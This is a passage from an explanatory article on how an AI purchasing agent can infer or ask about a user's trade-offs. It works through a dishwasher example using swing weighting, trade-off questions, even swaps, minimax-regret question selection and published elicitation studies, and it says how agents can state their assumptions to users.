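An agent might avoid asking by inferring the user's priorities from what the user has written. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye et al., 2025) tested two ways of doing this. In LISTEN-U, a language model turns a written description of the user's priorities into weights and uses them to score every option. It then examines the full details of the top-scoring option, revises the weights and scores the options again. In LISTEN-T, the model picks a winner from each of several random batches and then chooses among the winners, without setting weights.

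Jovine and colleagues used these methods to choose headphones, flights and university exam timetables. For each choice, someone experienced in the task wrote a description of what they wanted and ranked the best options. The methods generally came closer to that ranking than equal weighting of all the numerical attributes. LISTEN-U did less well when the description contained hard limits, and its results improved markedly when the researchers removed the budget and required features from the headphones description. This is another reason to apply hard limits first.

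The descriptions in these tests were much more detailed than "a reliable dishwasher at a good price", but they still left a lot unspecified. When other people used the same descriptions to make their own choices, many of their top picks weren't on the original person's ranked list. Further rounds of LISTEN-U can't settle such differences, because the model is criticising its own choice and gets no new information about the user.

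The user's words can still be useful evidence. Suppose the user adds that the last dishwasher flooded the kitchen. The agent might reasonably raise the chance of a $100 rate to 50% and lower the chances of $30 and $5 to 45% and 5%. The expected regret is now $48.25 for C and $69.50 for B, so C becomes the best silent choice. But acting on this new best guess is not much safer than before, because a full answer is still worth $48.25, only a little less than it was.

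Inference is more useful for drafting an assumption that the user can correct. LISTEN-U suits this better than LISTEN-T because the agent can convert its weights into dollars per point of failure risk and show the user the result. With LISTEN-T, the agent could show only which options lost.

### Developers' rules and payment approvals

The rules AI developers publish for their models' behavior can influence what an agent does by default. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's rules deal directly with unclear trade-offs.

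According to the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an agent and its user should agree on which steps the agent may take, what it may spend and when it must pause for approval. If the preferred trade-off between cost, speed and quality is unclear, the agent should clarify it when practical, and otherwise make a reasonable assumption that would be acceptable across plausible scenarios. This supports choosing dishwasher B, which has the smallest worst-case regret. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe revisions to the spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to these rules.

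The *Model Spec* also tells agents to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. This is essentially the value-of-information argument without the numbers. The document suggests stating an assumption when a question would be trivial, and warns that a wrong assumption could lead to an irreversible financial transaction. It also warns that too many confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically.

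One of its examples shows how an agent can follow these rules and still hide a trade-off. A user asks the agent to book a business trip from San Francisco to London. Before booking, the agent lists its plan, including a total budget of $4,000 and the line "I'll assume you prefer non-stop," and asks for approval. The plan doesn't show how much more a non-stop flight would cost. The difference might be $50 or $900, and the user would need to know which before deciding whether to object.

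The format that OpenAI suggests for recording an agreement has a similar gap. Its named fields are all limits: permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and restrictions on tools. A free-text field holds other details. With a maximum cost of $600, the agent could buy A, B or D, and the named fields wouldn't show how much the user would pay for reliability. The agent could put a rate in the free-text field, but only if it thought to do so.

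These rules also differ in how easily developers can override them. Developers can't override the requirement to stay within an agreed scope. The advice about stating assumptions is only a guideline, and a developer's instructions can override it even by implication, so a shop could set up its agent to volunteer fewer assumptions. A separate honesty rule requires the agent to be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and a developer can override it only explicitly.

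Payment approvals also emphasize limits. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay for things. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before approving the payment, for example by Face ID. For the dishwasher, those details would be the shop, machine B, $520 and the card. This review protects the user from an unexpected charge, but they could check every detail without learning that another machine was $140 cheaper.

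The approval step is nevertheless a good place to state an assumption. The user is already reviewing the purchase and can still change it easily, and one more sentence takes little time to read. If the agent has to request approval anyway, it has little reason to leave the explanation until the order confirmation.

### Wording a flag

A flag should let the user correct the agent without redoing the analysis. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues argue in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that users need to be able to check whether an agent has understood their preferences, and to correct misunderstandings before it does something irrevocable. A message about a trade-off should name the conflict, describe the options in real units, state the agent's assumption, explain what would change the choice and let the user correct the agent in one step.

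This question does almost none of that:

> "How important is reliability to you, on a scale from 1 to 10?"

An answer of 8 would fit any of the three machines. A better version would be:

> "The more reliable dishwashers cost more. A is $380, and about 18 in 100 fail within five years. B is $520, and about 8 in 100 fail. C is $690, and about 5 in 100 fail. I'd choose B, assuming that going from 18 failures to 8 is worth $140 to you but going from 8 to 5 isn't worth another $170. Would you like A, B or C?"

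The user can answer with one letter. The recommendation may influence the reply, so an agent asking mainly to learn the user's rate could leave out the sentence about B. Many users would probably prefer to have the recommendation, since they asked the agent to choose for them.

A poor statement after the purchase might be:

> "I ordered B, which offers the best balance of price and reliability."

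This hides the assumed rate and gives the user nothing to disagree with. The agent could write instead:

> "I ordered B for $520. A costs $140 less, but about 18 in 100 fail within five years, compared with 8 in 100 for B. I assumed the lower risk was worth the extra money to you. I also passed over C, which costs $170 more than B and has a failure rate of 5 in 100. You can switch for free by replying A or C before 6 pm."

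Neither good version includes a rate per point, because the user only has to judge the two price differences. Mentioning both A and C also lets the user correct the agent in either direction.

If the failure rates are uncertain, the agent should tell the user. For example, if the rates come from a survey of only 200 owners, the agent could add that B's rate might be anywhere from 5 to 13 in 100. The user might then prefer to wait while the agent looks for better data.

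The agent also learns from the reply where the user's rate lies relative to the two breakpoints, which is enough to complete this purchase. But a reply of B wouldn't be enough to choose between two other machines if the better one depended on whether the rate was above or below $30. A list of options also becomes hard to judge when the machines differ in noise, running costs and delivery time as well.

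## Asking with swing weighting

When a shortlist is too long for one message, or the options differ in too many ways to judge at a glance, an agent can ask about the criteria instead of the options. If it asks only "Which matters more to you, price or reliability?", the answer won't reflect how much the options differ on either.

Suppose the user replies that reliability matters nearly twice as much as price, and the agent turns this into a weight of 0.65 for failure risk and 0.35 for price. B wins. The agent then finds a fifth machine, E, which costs $1,000 and has a failure risk of 4%. That doubles the price range to $620 and stretches the risk range to 14 points, so the agent rescales the scores and applies the same weights:

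| Machine | Total without E | Total with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| E | – | 0.65 |

C now ranks first, although nothing about the user has changed. As with the $1,200 luxury machine, the same weights now imply a different trade-off rate, about $82 per point of failure risk instead of $44. The user had no reason to revise the answer, because the question didn't include a range.

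### Do people respond to the range?

Researchers can test any way of asking for weights by widening one range and checking whether the answers change enough. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two such experiments. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes the design, which used job offers. The starting salary ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, and the annual holiday ranged either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so its weight relative to salary should roughly double.

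Fischer compared three methods. With direct weights, people said how important each range was. With swing weights, they judged the smaller difference as a fraction of the larger one, such as judging that going from 5 to 25 days of holiday was worth a fifth as much as going from $25,000 to $35,000. With trade-off weights, they adjusted the more important range, for instance by lowering the top salary, until the two differences mattered equally.

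Monat gives the results on an index that is 0 when people ignore the range and 1 when they adjust their weights fully:

| Method | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Direct importance weights | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 |
| Trade-off weights | 0.63 to 0.78 |

People giving direct weights saw the ranges but hardly used them, so an agent can't fix the importance question just by adding the ranges to it. Fischer's explanation is that people take ranges into account when the task makes them compare a difference on one attribute with a difference on another. Trade-off weights did best on this test but had their own bias, giving the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

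The gap between 0.12 and 0.62 is large enough to change which dishwasher the agent buys. When E joins the list, the ratio of the price weight to the risk weight should rise from 0.54 to 1 to keep the rate at $44 per point. A user who made 62% of that adjustment would have a ratio of about 0.82, or $54 per point, and the agent would still buy B. A user who made 12% of it would have a rate of about $75 per point, and the agent would buy C.

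At $54, though, the user is close to the $56.67 at which C becomes the top choice. Other studies have also found weaker responses to attribute ranges than Fischer did. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods and found that people adjusted too little with both. Monat puts their average at 0.34 on the same index. Training may not help much. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, report that their students say they understand swing weights and then go back to judging importance. A colleague of theirs says that clients, too, seem to understand variation when it is explained but then forget it.

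Monat concludes that swing weighting asks for something people can't do. In Monat's car example, a buyer with a sensitivity of 0.62 would give weights that still put the cheapest car ahead of the most expensive one, by 5.07 to 4.94 out of 10. Monat's wider, fixed scales would let people give ordinary importance weights instead. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on a range people had in mind were no better than weights given for stated ranges. The car example is also extreme, since price gets most of the weight but hardly varies. Swing weighting is still clearly better than asking about importance, but its answers are rough, and an agent should check them before relying on them.

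### The procedure

An agent can carry out swing weighting in six steps:

1. Describe an imaginary option that has the worst level on every criterion.
2. Ask which criterion the user would move to its best level first if only one could change, then which would come second, and so on.
3. Give the first of these improvements, or swings, 100 points.
4. Ask how many points each of the other swings is worth by comparison. A swing worth half as much as the first gets 50.
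5. Divide each number by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
6. Tell the user what the weights imply and ask whether that sounds right.

The worst and best levels should come from options the user could choose. If E is over the user's budget, its $1,000 price shouldn't set the worst level for price. The Government Analysis Function recommends asking for a ranking before any numbers, because people's rankings tend to be more repeatable than their direct ratings.

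Troffaes and Sahlin show how to give the points an exact meaning. If the price swing gets 70 points, the user should be equally happy with getting that swing for certain and with a 70% chance of getting the 100-point swing. Few shoppers would want to think about a dishwasher this way, and Baron warns that hypothetical gambles distort people's answers. An agent is better off using the definition to interpret the points than asking the user to consider gambles.

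### Adding delivery to the dishwashers

Suppose the user also cares about delivery. Machine A takes five days to arrive, B and D take 10, and C takes two. B still dominates D, and E is excluded, so the choice is between A, B and C.

The imaginary worst machine costs $690, has an 18% chance of failing within five years and takes 10 days to arrive. The user would first cut the failure risk to 5%, which therefore gets 100 points. Cutting the price to $380 gets 70 points, and cutting the wait to two days gets 20. The total is 190, which gives these weights and scores:

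| | Failure risk | Price | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.11 | |
| A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.434 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.607 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.632 |

C comes first, but B would win if delivery had fewer than about 15 points. Price and failure risk largely cancel out between B and C, so the choice depends on an eight-day difference in delivery, the criterion the user cares about least. The user gave delivery a round number of points, which could easily have been 10. The result is almost as sensitive to the price points, since B would also win if they rose from 70 to about 79.

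It helps to convert the points into money. The user gave 70 points to a saving of $310, so each point is worth about $4.43. The drop in failure risk from 18% to 5% is worth about $443, or $34 for each percentage point, and delivery eight days sooner is worth about $89. C costs $170 more than B and offers $102 of extra reliability and $89 of faster delivery, so C is ahead by only $21.

If the user doesn't care about the wait, buying C would leave them $68 worse off than buying B. That is about 10% of C's price, above the rough 5% minimum for a material assumption, so the agent should mention delivery before it pays. The user is also unlikely to expect delivery to decide the choice, having just called it the least important of the three.

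The money figures are also the best way to check the answers. Someone who gave failure risk 100 points and price 70 may be surprised that this means paying $443 to go from 18 failures in 100 to 5. If the user says $300 is closer and leaves the value of delivery at $89, B becomes the best machine. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, includes a similar check, in which a facilitator explains what each criterion contributed and asks whether the ranking fits the group's expectations. The guide then varies the weights, and in its example a change of 10 percentage points in the weight of the main criterion is enough to swap the top two options.

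The Government Analysis Function tells public bodies to weight only the benefits, then compare the total benefit with the cost. An agent could do the same by weighing failure risk against delivery and asking separately what the improvements are worth in dollars.

### Asking for less than exact points

The shortest version of the method asks only for the order of the swings. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, proposed it under the second of those names. A formula then supplies the weights. With N criteria, the one in position i gets:

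wᵢ = (1 ÷ N) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)

These are called rank order centroid weights, the average of all the weightings that fit the ranking. For three criteria, they are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found them better at picking the best option than other rank-based formulas of the time. Danielson (2023) reports in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that newer formulas do better still.

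For the dishwashers, the formula also picks C, by 0.722 to 0.622. That lead is about four times as large as with the user's own points. Danielson notes that centroid weights tend to favour the top criterion, and here they imply that the user would pay $52 per point of failure risk instead of $34. An agent that looked only at the totals would mistake a close decision for a clear one and leave out the message about delivery.

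The agent can avoid this by treating the ranking as a limit on the weights instead of converting it into a single set of weights. Under every weighting that puts failure risk first, price second and delivery third, C does at least as well as A, so the agent can drop A. The ranking doesn't settle the choice between B and C. If failure risk and price each have half the weight and delivery has almost none, B scores 0.66 and C scores 0.50.

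Some methods let people rank criteria and also show roughly how far apart they are. Danielson describes one by Simos in which people arrange cards from the least to the most important criterion and put blank cards between them to show larger gaps. In a chat, a user could say that one swing matters "much more" or "only slightly more" than the next.

Users can also give ranges instead of single numbers, which Troffaes and Sahlin call imprecise swing weighting. Suppose the user says that the price swing is worth between 60 and 80 points and faster delivery between 10 and 30. B then beats A by at least 22 points whatever the exact values, so the agent can rule out A. C could be anywhere from 11 points behind B to 20 points ahead, so the choice between them is still open. If the user could narrow the ranges to 60 to 75 for price and 20 to 30 for delivery, C would beat B throughout and the agent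 could stop asking. One complication is that the user may not be sure which swing is the largest, and the standard procedure needs the largest as its 100-point reference.

Another difficulty is that nobody would sell the imaginary machine, a dishwasher with the price of C, the reliability of A and the delivery time of B. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on an invasive species, considers such extreme combinations unnatural for its problem and uses Troffaes and Sahlin's more general method instead. In their own example, every attribute starts at its best level and one at a time gets slightly worse.

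An agent could start from an ordinary machine and ask which change would bother the user most: paying $100 more, four more failures in 100, or waiting three more days. Suppose the user gives these 73, 100 and 24 points. Each change covers only part of its range, so the agent scales up the points. The full price range of $310 is 3.1 times $100, so 73 points become about 226. Once the agent has scaled the other two the same way, the weights are almost identical to those from the full swings. This method works only if value changes linearly across each range, but it lets the user consider realistic changes.

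### The swing weight matrix

Parnell and Trainor developed a different tool for people who keep slipping back into judging importance. It is a grid with importance across the top and the amount of variation between the options down the side, and each criterion goes in one cell. A criterion must get more weight than any that is lower on one scale and no higher on the other, so a criterion in the cell for high importance and large variation must outweigh those in every other cell. The grid doesn't settle, for example, whether a very important criterion that hardly varies should outweigh a moderately important one that varies a lot, so people have to judge such cases themselves.

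The US Army used the matrix in a 2005 study of which bases to close or reorganise, with 40 criteria and about 100 installations. The analysts gave land for manoeuvring heavy vehicles 100 points and facilities for practising urban combat only 10. A senior official objected that urban combat training was critical to the war on terrorism. The analysts explained that they had defined importance as how hard a feature would be to change. The official accepted the weight after they pointed out that the Army could build an urban combat facility at another base but could hardly acquire that much land.

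How much the options vary is a matter of fact, so the agent can fill in that side of the grid without asking the user. One later version of the matrix has a row for criteria that vary so little that they don't affect the decision. If the dishwashers' running costs differ by only $3 a year, the agent can put running cost in that row and not ask about it, even if the user cares a lot about energy bills.

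The other side of the grid is more of a problem. Unless the agent defines importance as carefully as the Army's analysts did, it is again just asking the user how important each criterion is. In some studies, the analysts also assigned points to the cells in advance, and the people they advised preferred this because it saved time. If an agent did the same, the points could easily become another unstated weighting. A user who calls both price and reliability very important might put both in the top cell. If the agent then gives each 100 points and delivery 20, it buys B without having asked whether a $310 saving matters as much as 13 fewer failures in 100.

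### Swing weighting in a chat

The full procedure takes three messages. The first describes the worst machine and asks for a ranking:

> "Imagine a dishwasher that costs $690 and takes 10 days to arrive, and about 18 in 100 of them fail within five years. You can improve one thing: cut the price to $380, cut the failures to 5 in 100, or get it in 2 days. Which would you choose first, and which second?"

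The user chooses fewer failures, then the lower price. The agent now asks for the points:

> "If the drop in failures is worth 100 points, how many points would you give to the lower price, and how many to the faster delivery? A rough range is fine."

The user replies "70 and maybe 20", and the agent plays the result back:

> "That puts C slightly ahead of B. C costs $170 more, but about 5 in 100 fail instead of 8, and it arrives in 2 days instead of 10. If getting it eight days sooner is worth less than about $70 to you, B is the better buy. Which should I order?"

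The last message contains everything the user needs to choose between B and C, and the agent could have sent most of it at the start. With three serious candidates, describing them and asking "A, B or C?" is quicker than asking two questions about a hypothetical machine. Swing weighting becomes worthwhile when there are too many candidates to describe, when new ones keep appearing, or when the agent will make the same kind of purchase repeatedly. For a landlord fitting out twelve flats, two extra questions are worth asking to get a better trade-off rate. The agent should then store the answers as $34 per point of failure risk and $11 per day of waiting, rather than as weights.

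Most uses of the method involve much larger decisions. The British guide on options appraisal calls for a trained facilitator and at least half a day for anything beyond the simplest workshop. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) used the method in individual interviews about the future energy supply of a German university, with 11 criteria and 691 possible systems. The interviews also brought out reasons that the weights alone would not have shown. One participant gave the diversity of energy sources no weight, reasoning that more technologies would need more staff.

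People can do swing weighting without a facilitator, at least in surveys. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (Whichello, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 459 Dutch adults with diabetes completed a swing-weighting exercise online as part of a survey about glucose monitors. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, lung cancer patients completed one on their own, and their feedback suggested that the online format wasn't a problem. Carers in the pilot for *Treatment preferences in spinal muscular atrophy* struggled more to value the levels between worst and best and used shortcuts, so the researchers simplified that part. All these people had agreed to take part in a study about a serious illness, and someone buying a dishwasher will probably have less patience.

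For most purchases, the agent can stop after the first message. The user's ranking is enough to rule out A, and the user can choose between B and C without assigning points.

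## Asking with trade-off questions

With swing weighting, the user compares improvements over whole ranges, and the agent works out the dollar amounts afterwards. With a trade-off question, the user considers dollars from the start, weighing one specific change against another, such as $140 against 10 fewer failures in every 100 machines. The agent can ask for the exact point at which the two balance, or only for a yes or no.

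### Indifference, choice and pricing out

An indifference question asks for the balancing point:

> "A costs $380, and about 18 in 100 fail within five years. If only 8 in 100 of another machine failed in that time, at what price would the two be equally good for you?"

Suppose the user says $600. The user would therefore pay $220 to remove 10 points of risk, or $22 per point. To get the weights, the agent rearranges the formula from the first section. The risk weight divided by the price weight is 22 × 13 ÷ 310, or about 0.92, so the price weight is 1 ÷ 1.92, or about 0.52. B has the 8% risk and costs $520, so it is worth $80 more to this user than A.

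Comparing B with C, unlike comparing A with B, requires the agent to assume that a point is worth about as much between 8% and 5% as between 18% and 8%. That assumption could be quite inaccurate without changing the result. At $22 each, the three points are worth $66, but C costs $170 more than B, so a point would have to be worth about 2.6 times as much in the lower range for C to be the better choice.

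*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* describes a variant in which the question names two offers and asks how much the second one's price would have to change to make them equally good. An answer of plus $80 means the second offer could cost $80 more, so the sign shows which offer the user prefers and the amount shows by how much. In that 2026 paper, language models answered on the user's behalf, and their answers were inconsistent with one another. An agent should ask the user such questions instead of guessing the answers.

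Many people couldn't name their balancing point for a dishwasher. A choice question is easier:

> "Would you pay $140 more to cut the chance of a failure from 18 in 100 to 8 in 100?"

A yes means the user's rate is at least $14 per point, and a no means it is at most $14. The agent learns less from this than from an exact price, since a yes is consistent with a rate of $15 or $150. The question should state both sides of the exchange. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, each question offered two options and stated a benefit and a downside of each.

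Pricing out means converting every criterion into money. It is useful when there are more than two, so suppose the user again cares about delivery, which takes five days for A, 10 for B and two for C. The agent asks for the most the user would pay to go from 18 failures in 100 to 5, and to get the machine in two days instead of 10. The user says $300 and $40. With straight lines, that is about $23 per point and $5 per day. The agent then adds to each price what the machine's shortcomings cost this user:

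| | Price | Risk above 5% | Wait beyond 2 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $380 | $300 | $15 | $695 |
| B | $520 | $69 | $40 | $629 |
| C | $690 | $0 | $0 | $690 |

B comes first by $61. In the swing-weighting example, the user's points implied values of $443 and $89 for the same two improvements, and C came first. If one user gave both sets of answers, the agent would have to ask which set better matched their preferences.

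### Questions at the breakpoints

For price and risk alone, two yes-or-no questions show where the user's rate lies relative to the breakpoints of $14 and $56.67, which is all the agent needs to choose among A, B and C:

| Pay $140 more to go from 18 failures in 100 to 8? | Pay another $170 to go from 8 to 5? | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| No | No need to ask | A |
| Yes | No | B |
| Yes | Yes | C |

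The agent never finds out whether someone who ends up with B would pay $15 or $55 per point, but the choice would be B either way.

An agent that tried to measure the rate itself would need more questions. Suppose it knows that the rate is between $5 and $100 and always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range, starting at $52.50. A user with a rate of $13 would have to answer five questions before the agent could rule out B, whereas the answer to the first breakpoint question would be enough.

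The saving grows with the shortlist. If 16 machines were each best at some rate, there would be 15 breakpoints. The agent could find the right machine in four questions by starting with the middle breakpoint and halving the list each time, and the user would look at only two machines at once.

The drawback is that the answers don't carry over well to new estimates. If B's failure risk is actually 11%, the breakpoints move to $20 and about $28. A user who said yes and then no could be above or below either one, so the agent would have to ask again. If the user had instead given an indifference answer of $22, the agent could still choose B.

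### What the agent can calculate and what it has to ask

Part of the value of reliability can be calculated from repair costs. If a typical repair costs $200, each percentage point of failure risk costs the user $2 on average. At that rate, A comes to $416, B to $536 and C to $700, so A is cheapest by $120. Anything the user would pay beyond $2 per point is for avoiding the trouble of a breakdown, such as waiting at home for a technician and washing dishes by hand.

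B beats A only if avoiding that trouble is worth more than $12 per point, or $1,200 per breakdown. C beats B only if avoiding it is worth more than about $5,470 per breakdown. These are the same rates as before in different units, but some users who would happily pay $140 for "8 in 100 instead of 18" may balk at paying $1,200 to avoid one bad week. The agent could show both versions if the user hesitates.

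The agent can look up the repair bill, the warranty and the usual wait for a technician. It can't look up how much this user minds. A good question does the arithmetic first and leaves only the rest to the user:

> "B costs $140 more than A but should save you about $20 in repairs on average. Would you pay the other $120 to cut the chance of a breakdown from 18 in 100 to 8 in 100?"

Mentioning the repairs also prevents double counting. If the user's answer of $14 per point already included repair costs, an agent that added $2 for repairs would get $16 and wrongly conclude that B was ahead.

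An agent that skips the question and buys whichever machine has the lowest expected cost sets the value of the user's trouble at zero. The repair bill alone would justify B only if it came to more than $1,400, far more than the price of a new machine. The case for B therefore depends almost entirely on how much avoiding that trouble is worth to the user, which only the user knows. The financial cost of a breakdown also differs between users. A landlord with a maintenance contract might pay nothing for a repair, while someone who would have to borrow the $200 stands to lose more than the average suggests.

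### Even swaps

*Even swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 1998) proposes a way to make trade-offs one at a time without setting weights. The user imagines changing an option on one criterion and says what change on another would exactly make up for it, so the adjusted option is as good as the real one. Once such changes make all the options equal on a criterion, the user can ignore that criterion. The user repeats this until one option dominates the rest.

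For the dishwashers with delivery included, the agent could bring A and C to B's levels. It first asks how much cheaper each would have to be if it took 10 days to arrive, and then what change in price would balance a failure risk of 8%:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $380, 18%, 5 days | $520, 8%, 10 days | $690, 5%, 2 days |
| After the delivery swaps | $355, 18%, 10 days | $520, 8%, 10 days | $650, 5%, 10 days |
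| After the risk swaps | $585, 8%, 10 days | $520, 8%, 10 days | $580, 8%, 10 days |

Only price still differs, and B is cheapest. When every swap goes through price, as here, the method amounts to pricing out each machine separately. But a swap can pair any two criteria. In course slides, Hilton (2022), in *Making Decisions*, works through the original example, in which a consultant named Alan Miller has to rent one of five offices:

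| | Parkway | Lombard | Baranov | Montana | Pierpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute (minutes) | 45 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Access to clients | 50% | 80% | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| Office services | A | B | C | A | C |
| Size (square feet) | 800 | 700 | 500 | 950 | 700 |
| Monthly cost | $1,850 | $1,700 | $1,500 | $1,900 | $1,750 |

Lombard dominates Pierpoint, so Miller drops Pierpoint. Miller also drops Parkway, because Montana matches or beats it on everything except cost, where the gap is only $50. Miller then treats Baranov's commute as 25 minutes, longer than it really is, and raises its client access to 78% to compensate. The three remaining offices now have the same commute, so Miller can ignore it. Next, Miller adjusts all three to grade B services, which adds $200 to Baranov's cost and takes $100 off Montana's. Lombard now dominates Baranov. Miller decides that 250 more square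 feet at Lombard would be worth $250 a month. With that adjustment, Lombard is as big as Montana but costs $150 more and has worse client access, so Miller chooses Montana.

Miller needed only four swaps because some options were dropped along the way. Making every option equal to a reference option on all but one criterion takes up to (options − 1) × (criteria − 1) swaps, or 16 for the full table.

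Each swap concerns a specific change from a specific starting point, so the method doesn't depend on straight-line scores. In a slide deck, Hilton reminds users that a change's value depends on where it starts, and advises them to do the easy swaps first.

Some swaps are impossible. Suppose the agent asked how much longer the user would wait for A if its risk fell from 18% to 8%. At $23 per point of risk and $5 per day of waiting, the answer is about 46 days, far outside the range on offer. Bhattacharjya and Kephart prove in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* that the reverse swap must then be possible, if neither option is better on both criteria and the user's answers are consistent. Here the agent would lengthen A's wait from five days to 10 and ask what cut in risk would make up for it, which is about one point.

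Software can suggest the swaps. Mustajoki and Hämäläinen (2005), in *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier*, track the weights that fit the user's answers and use them to find options that are dominated for practical purposes and criteria that suit the next swap. Bhattacharjya and Kephart's system uses probabilities instead. In simulations with five criteria and eight options, it needed an average of 11.5 steps, or 14.4 if it learned nothing from earlier answers. Those counts include steps that needed no answer from the user, such as deleting a dominated option. Bhattacharjya and Kephart consider the method practical for fewer than 10 options, but they had not yet tested their system with people.

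### Letting an algorithm pick the next question

With two criteria, the agent can use the breakpoints to decide which questions to ask, but with more criteria it needs a rule for choosing the next comparison based on the answers so far.

One such rule follows from minimax regret. Boutilier and colleagues outline it as a loop:

1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret, and the rival that causes that regret.
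2. If the regret is below a set tolerance, stop and choose that option.
3. Otherwise, ask the user to choose between the option and its rival.
4. Discard every weighting that conflicts with the answer, and start again.

If the user's rate is between $5 and $100, the first option is B, with a maximum regret of $130, and the rival is C. The agent asks "B or C?" If the user picks C, the rate must be above $56.67 and the agent can stop. If the user picks B, B's maximum regret falls to $90 and the rival becomes A. An agent with a tolerance of $100 would then buy B, and one with a lower tolerance would ask "A or B?" The loop produces the two breakpoint questions without a list of breakpoints, so it also works when there are too many criteria to make one.

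Boutilier and colleagues expected this rule to do well, but they tested a version that asked whether the value of a feature was above or below some number, not one that asked for comparisons. In a simulated car rental with 26 attributes and users who never made a mistake, 80 questions cut the maximum regret from about 18% of the best option's value to under 2%. A rule that always halved the largest remaining uncertainty did much worse, because it used questions on combinations that no available car had.

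PAPRIKA, a method used in commercial decision software, is designed to rank every possible combination of levels, including combinations that nobody sells. The user starts with pairs that differ on only two criteria. After each answer, the software removes all the pairs whose order follows from the answers so far. For example, suppose a user prefers cutting failures from 18 in 100 to 5 over cutting the price from $690 to $380. The user also prefers that price cut over getting the machine eight days sooner. The user must then prefer fewer failures to faster delivery, so the software skips that question. At the end, a linear program finds points that reproduce all the answers.

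With eight criteria at four levels each, there are more than two billion pairs in which each option is better on at least one criterion, but a user has to compare only about 95 of them. Five criteria at three levels each take about 25 comparisons. That many comparisons is reasonable for a hospital that will use the resulting points for years, but far too many for someone buying one dishwasher.

A user can also compare whole options without breaking them into criteria. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026), the user says how strongly they prefer one option to another. After each answer, the algorithm ranks the options again and asks the user to compare the top-ranked option with the next-highest one it hasn't yet been compared with. It stops once it estimates at most a 10% chance that the top-ranked option is more than 5% worse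 than the best option. In simulations with a cap on the number of questions, this cut the comparisons that followed an initial set by 11% to 36%.

Even so, at those rates a user with 15 options would still make about 34 to 42 comparisons, while an agent that knew that only price and risk mattered could finish in four questions. But comparing whole options lets the user consider things the agent never listed, such as the look of the door.

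*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to converse with the user and a separate statistical model to track how much weight the user gives each criterion. The system chooses between several types of question based on how much each should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the options. In tests with simulated investors, it recommended better portfolios after the first few questions than the comparison methods did, but mixing question types made its later recommendations less stable.

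For a single purchase, the agent only needs to know which machine ranks first. Once it knows that the user's rate is between $14 and $56.67, it should buy B. But A and C swap second and third place at $23.85, so a system designed to settle the full ranking would keep asking questions to find out which of them came second.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

Researchers have tested most of these algorithms only on simulated users. The 2026 study *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* is an exception. It asked people how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Participants compared the results of whole policies, rather than patients or their characteristics as in earlier studies. The results covered six criteria: years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the share of waiting patients who get a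 transplant, the same share for each of two disadvantaged groups, and how far the hearts travel.

Each question was a table showing two policies side by side, with a column for the differences, such as 692 fewer deaths a year. Participants chose one policy or answered "too close to call". In the first phase, which lasted up to 30 questions, the algorithm tracked the set of admissible weights and chose comparisons that cut through the middle of it. In the second, it worked through a long list of candidate weightings, discarding those that the answers ruled out, until it had estimated the weights to within a small error.

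The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions (range 17 to 74), while those who gave up stopped after an average of 8.3. The survey was about who lives and who dies, so people buying appliances, with less at stake, would probably give up sooner.

The researchers then asked each participant 10 more randomly chosen questions to see whether the weights predicted the answers. The linear model, which added up the weighted criteria, got 75.8% right, or 80.0% without the questions that participants found too close to call. Most of its errors were on close comparisons. When the researchers forgave errors where the two policies' scores differed by no more than 0.1, accuracy rose to 91.2%.

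Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing. The researchers gave these explanations, along with the earlier answers, to three language models and had them predict the same 10 answers:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 82.3% |
| Language models with answers and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language models that also had the linear model's weights | 72.3% to 79.2% |

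The best language model therefore did no better than simple addition, even when given the participants' own reasons. The difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four of 130 predictions, so it doesn't show that the linear model is better than the best language model. The gap is more convincing for language models without the weights, which got at least 12 fewer answers right than the linear model. This is another reason for an agent to calculate with the user's answers instead of relying on a model's judgment.

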